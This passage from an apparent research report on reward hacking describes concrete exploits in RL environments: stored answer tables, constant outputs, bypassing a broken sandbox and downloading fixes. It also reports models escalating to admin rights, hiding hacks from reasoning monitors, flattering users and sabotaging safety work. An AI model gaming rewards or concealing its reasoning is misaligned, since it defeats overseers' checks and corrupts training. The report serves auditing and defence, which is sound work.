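| Rewards for the wrong behaviour | 11 | Score passive and losing play |
| Failures of AI graders | 11 | Send oversized answers |
| Faulty task lists | 3 | Look for empty or unsorted tasks |
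| Stored answers | 2 | Use an attacker that can read the grader |

One repository can appear in several rows, so the counts do not add up to 114. Many of the flaws are ordinary software faults rather than exploits, but they also distort rewards. For example, if a grader crashes on long programs and returns a score of zero, the zero counts as a real result and training discourages long programs.

### Flaws that simple checks could have caught

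Leaked answers are the most common flaw, and an auditor can find them without being a skilled attacker. The auditor can submit a wrong answer to every task and search all the output, including error messages, for the reference answer or the names of hidden tests. A similar search of each project's version history would have caught many of the recoverable solutions. In 519 of 2,698 tasks from the MiMo coding environment, the finished code was still on another branch of the project inside the sandbox.

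Constant answers are just as easy to test for. In one task, the policy had to write a graphics driver, and the grader checked how it handled shaders, which are small graphics programs. In 93% of the visible test cases that compiled a shader, the correct result was a compilation failure. Always reporting failure accounted for about 80% of each of the three highest scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. That is about 0.57 to 0.61 points, compared with 0.37 for the best honest driver.

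In another task, the policy had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in browsers. Printing "error" for every program earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result.

The dummy policy that Wang and colleagues recommend, which gives an empty answer to every task, would not catch all such cases. In one environment, the task was to write code that separates valid cryptographic data from invalid data. The grader multiplied the pass rate on valid cases by the pass rate on invalid ones. A program that always answers "valid" passes all the valid cases and none of the invalid ones, so it scores zero. But a program that guesses at random passes half of each and earns a quarter of the credit. Zarov and colleagues calculated that a random guesser would have scored about 12,200 in total, eight times as much as a partial reference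 solution.

Their repair for tasks like this one uses a standard formula called Youden's J:

J = pass rate on valid cases + pass rate on invalid cases − 1

A constant verdict scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, a random guess scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a perfect program scores 1. The team also added tests to confirm that a program scores about zero if it always passes, always fails, returns nothing or gives a constant answer.

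### Exploits that simple checks would miss

In one task, the policy had to write a C compiler from scratch. The sandbox deliberately included the test programs and GCC, an existing compiler that the task used for its final steps. The designers had foreseen that a policy might store the correct outputs, so the environment graded each compiler again on altered copies of the programs. But the copies differed from the originals only in variable names and spacing.

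One agent ran GCC on the public programs and stored the results in a table. It indexed the table by a fingerprint of each program that ignored names and spacing, so all 518 altered programs matched an entry. The table scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. The team then added changes such as redundant brackets and rewritten constants, which raised the share of programs without a match from 0% to 98.6%. Zarov and colleagues think the only complete fix is to use new programs for every build.

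An auditor who tested this environment with a simple table of answers would have seen the defence work and approved it. An attacker that could read the grader's code might have done better, because the code showed exactly which alterations to ignore.

Other defences were not working at all. In a task to write a database server in Rust, one agent submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. The sandbox that should have prevented this had never worked, and the grader had silently run every submission without it. An auditor could have found the fault by submitting a forbidden program. The team now inspects the source code and the build instead of relying on restrictions while the program runs.

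Displaced exploits are harder to catch early because they appear only after a repair. When the team removed later versions of the code from the history of OpenSWE projects, some agents began to download the fix from GitHub, where developers had published it. In one audit, agents did this in 24 of 66 sessions. The average reward was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the others. In SWE-rebench V2, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

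An audit that only lists the flaws in the original environment would miss this second route. Attacking again after each repair could find it, but only if the attacker has the same network access as the policy. Some tasks need to download packages or models, so the team could not disconnect every environment. It wrote rules for each task about which sites and files the agents could reach. In some programming tasks, even an approved package service offered later versions of the project, so the rules had to block those as well.

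Some flaws depend on the policy as much as on the environment. In a cricket-betting task based on past matches, the policy won 61.8% of its bets, whereas well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues think the policy may have remembered results from its earlier training on text. The same task could be sound for a model whose training data ended before the matches, so an auditor would have to test the environment with each model before training it.

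### The policy as auditor

Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of flaw were first found in training sessions rather than in code reviews. The conclusion fits the compiler case and the displaced downloads. A policy makes far more attempts than an auditor can, and it becomes more skilled as it trains.

Zarov and colleagues do not report how many problems the first audit caught or describe its methods, so its quality is unknown. The 305 later fixes would be about 9% of the total if the audit led to 3,000 fixes, but 91% if it led to 30. The comparison with code review also leaves out the automated attacks that other teams use. A short program could have looked for the most common exploit in the record, reading leaked answers.

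Relying on training to expose flaws also has drawbacks. By the time a flaw shows up, the policy has usually earned reward from it. Because the training run doesn't label exploits, the team had to recognise each one in the session records. They could have missed a modest exploit that stayed out of the top three scores and matched none of the search patterns.

The team also had to avoid penalizing honest work when it made repairs during the run. In 23 repositories, it fixed checks that blocked legitimate programs or limits that hid results. It now records some warnings without acting on them, and lets an agent's work pass if a later check clears it.

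### Impossible tasks and rewarded workarounds

After its models broke into other companies' systems during the July 2026 security evaluation, OpenAI searched the models' reasoning and actions in millions of past training attempts and found similar problems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) traces part of the models' behaviour in the evaluation to tasks that had no honest solution and to rewards for unintended methods.

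In one training task, the policy had to recreate a software library by comparing its own outputs with those of a hidden original. The policy found a way to gain access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Cheating increased over the training runs that led up to the incident. In most cases, the models found answers on public websites or in a project's version history, as the Avalon agents did.

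Another task told the policy to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site. The site had no function for setting the timestamp. The policy gave itself administrator rights, changed the timestamp directly and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing also became more common in one run, especially when the task required tools or internet access that were missing.

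A developer can look for impossible tasks by checking whether a person or program can complete each one with only the tools the policy will have. This check would have exposed the missing function, but it would not help when a service fails during a run and makes a sound task impossible for a few hours. OpenAI writes that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the scale of its runs make it hard to ensure that every task has an honest solution.

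Workarounds can also be hard to distinguish from good work. OpenAI notes that developers often want an agent to find hidden efficiencies and shortcuts. A verifier that checks only the time on the post treats a permitted shortcut and a break-in the same, so the task designer has to specify which methods are acceptable.

OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. The alignment measures it announced after the incident mostly act during training or on the finished model. They include reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour across more kinds of task, and severity thresholds at which staff must intervene in a run. These measures could catch flaws an audit missed, but a reward model that penalises misbehaviour may have its own flaws that a policy can exploit.

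### Flaws in the feedback

A model trained with a faulty reward can also pass every check and be released to the public. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

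Changing the weights on rewards can make a flattering answer outscore an honest one, even if no single reward changes. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.66. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. An auditor therefore has to test the combined reward with its final weights.

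Results from OpenAI's standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. Human feedback was already well known to reward flattery, so an auditor could have compared the rewards for honest and flattering answers to the same questions.

A habit that nobody has thought of is harder to test for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later traced the habit to a reward for following the "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could choose. Responses in that style made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response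 about 78 times that of its other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" and "gremlin". The personality reward tended to score outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Before training, an auditor could run the same comparison for thousands of words and rank them by how much they seem to raise the score. But a word that the starting model rarely uses might not appear in the sample.

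The comparison also would not have shown how far the habit would spread. OpenAI gave the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company thinks later training reinforced the habit by reusing the model's own outputs as examples. It removed the reward and filtered its data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and ended up with the habit too.

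*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which developers read partly to catch reward hacking. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

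If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the first 100 were undisclosed, compared with about 46 of the 126, so undisclosed hacks would have roughly quadrupled. Over the same period, a monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown an apparent decline in hacking.

The run was small and was not part of any released model. But Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could not act on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. An auditor could have found the error before training by editing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checking whether the reward changed.

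### When exploits lead to wider misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can also learn to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and others (2025) gave a model documents that described reward hacks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments that they knew to be exploitable. As the model learned to hack, it also began to cooperate with malicious requests and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on the code for a safety-research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

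After safety training based on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable all worked better. Models told that hacking was acceptable still hacked, but they misbehaved much less in other ways. This suggests that part of the damage comes from training a model to do something it associates with being bad.

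*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes UK AISI's attempt to reproduce the result with open models, using versions of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to hack consistently, even though their instructions described the flaws and asked the models not to exploit them. Wider misbehaviour appeared in only some runs, with average rates of about 4 to 12% in the most affected ones. As in Google's run, one model learned to hack without mentioning it in its reasoning, which happened when training included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

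Other evidence suggests that learning to exploit training tasks does not always lead to wider misbehaviour. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B both became frequent hackers when trained on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks without documents about the exploits, and they also hacked more in some environments they had never seen. But their scores stayed close to zero on the six misbehaviour tests that MacDiarmid and others had used, apart from one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Both models do start to misbehave widely after fine-tuning on examples of insecure code. Failed attempts to reproduce the spread from hacking to wider misbehaviour may also have gone unpublished.

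More commonly, learned cheating seems to spread to a narrower range of behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on unit tests. The model scored 0% on the main test for wider misbehaviour, but it became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, while a comparison model became less deceptive. In another experiment, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to exploit tasks where cheating did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating did serious harm. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the cheating spread only between closely related tasks.

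The July 2026 incident is the clearest case outside an experiment. OpenAI found that its models had learned in training to exchange information through channels that nobody had provided for the purpose, and that training had reinforced this behavior. It thinks this probably made the models more likely to do the same during the evaluation. However, in preliminary tests on the same kind of task, using the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level.
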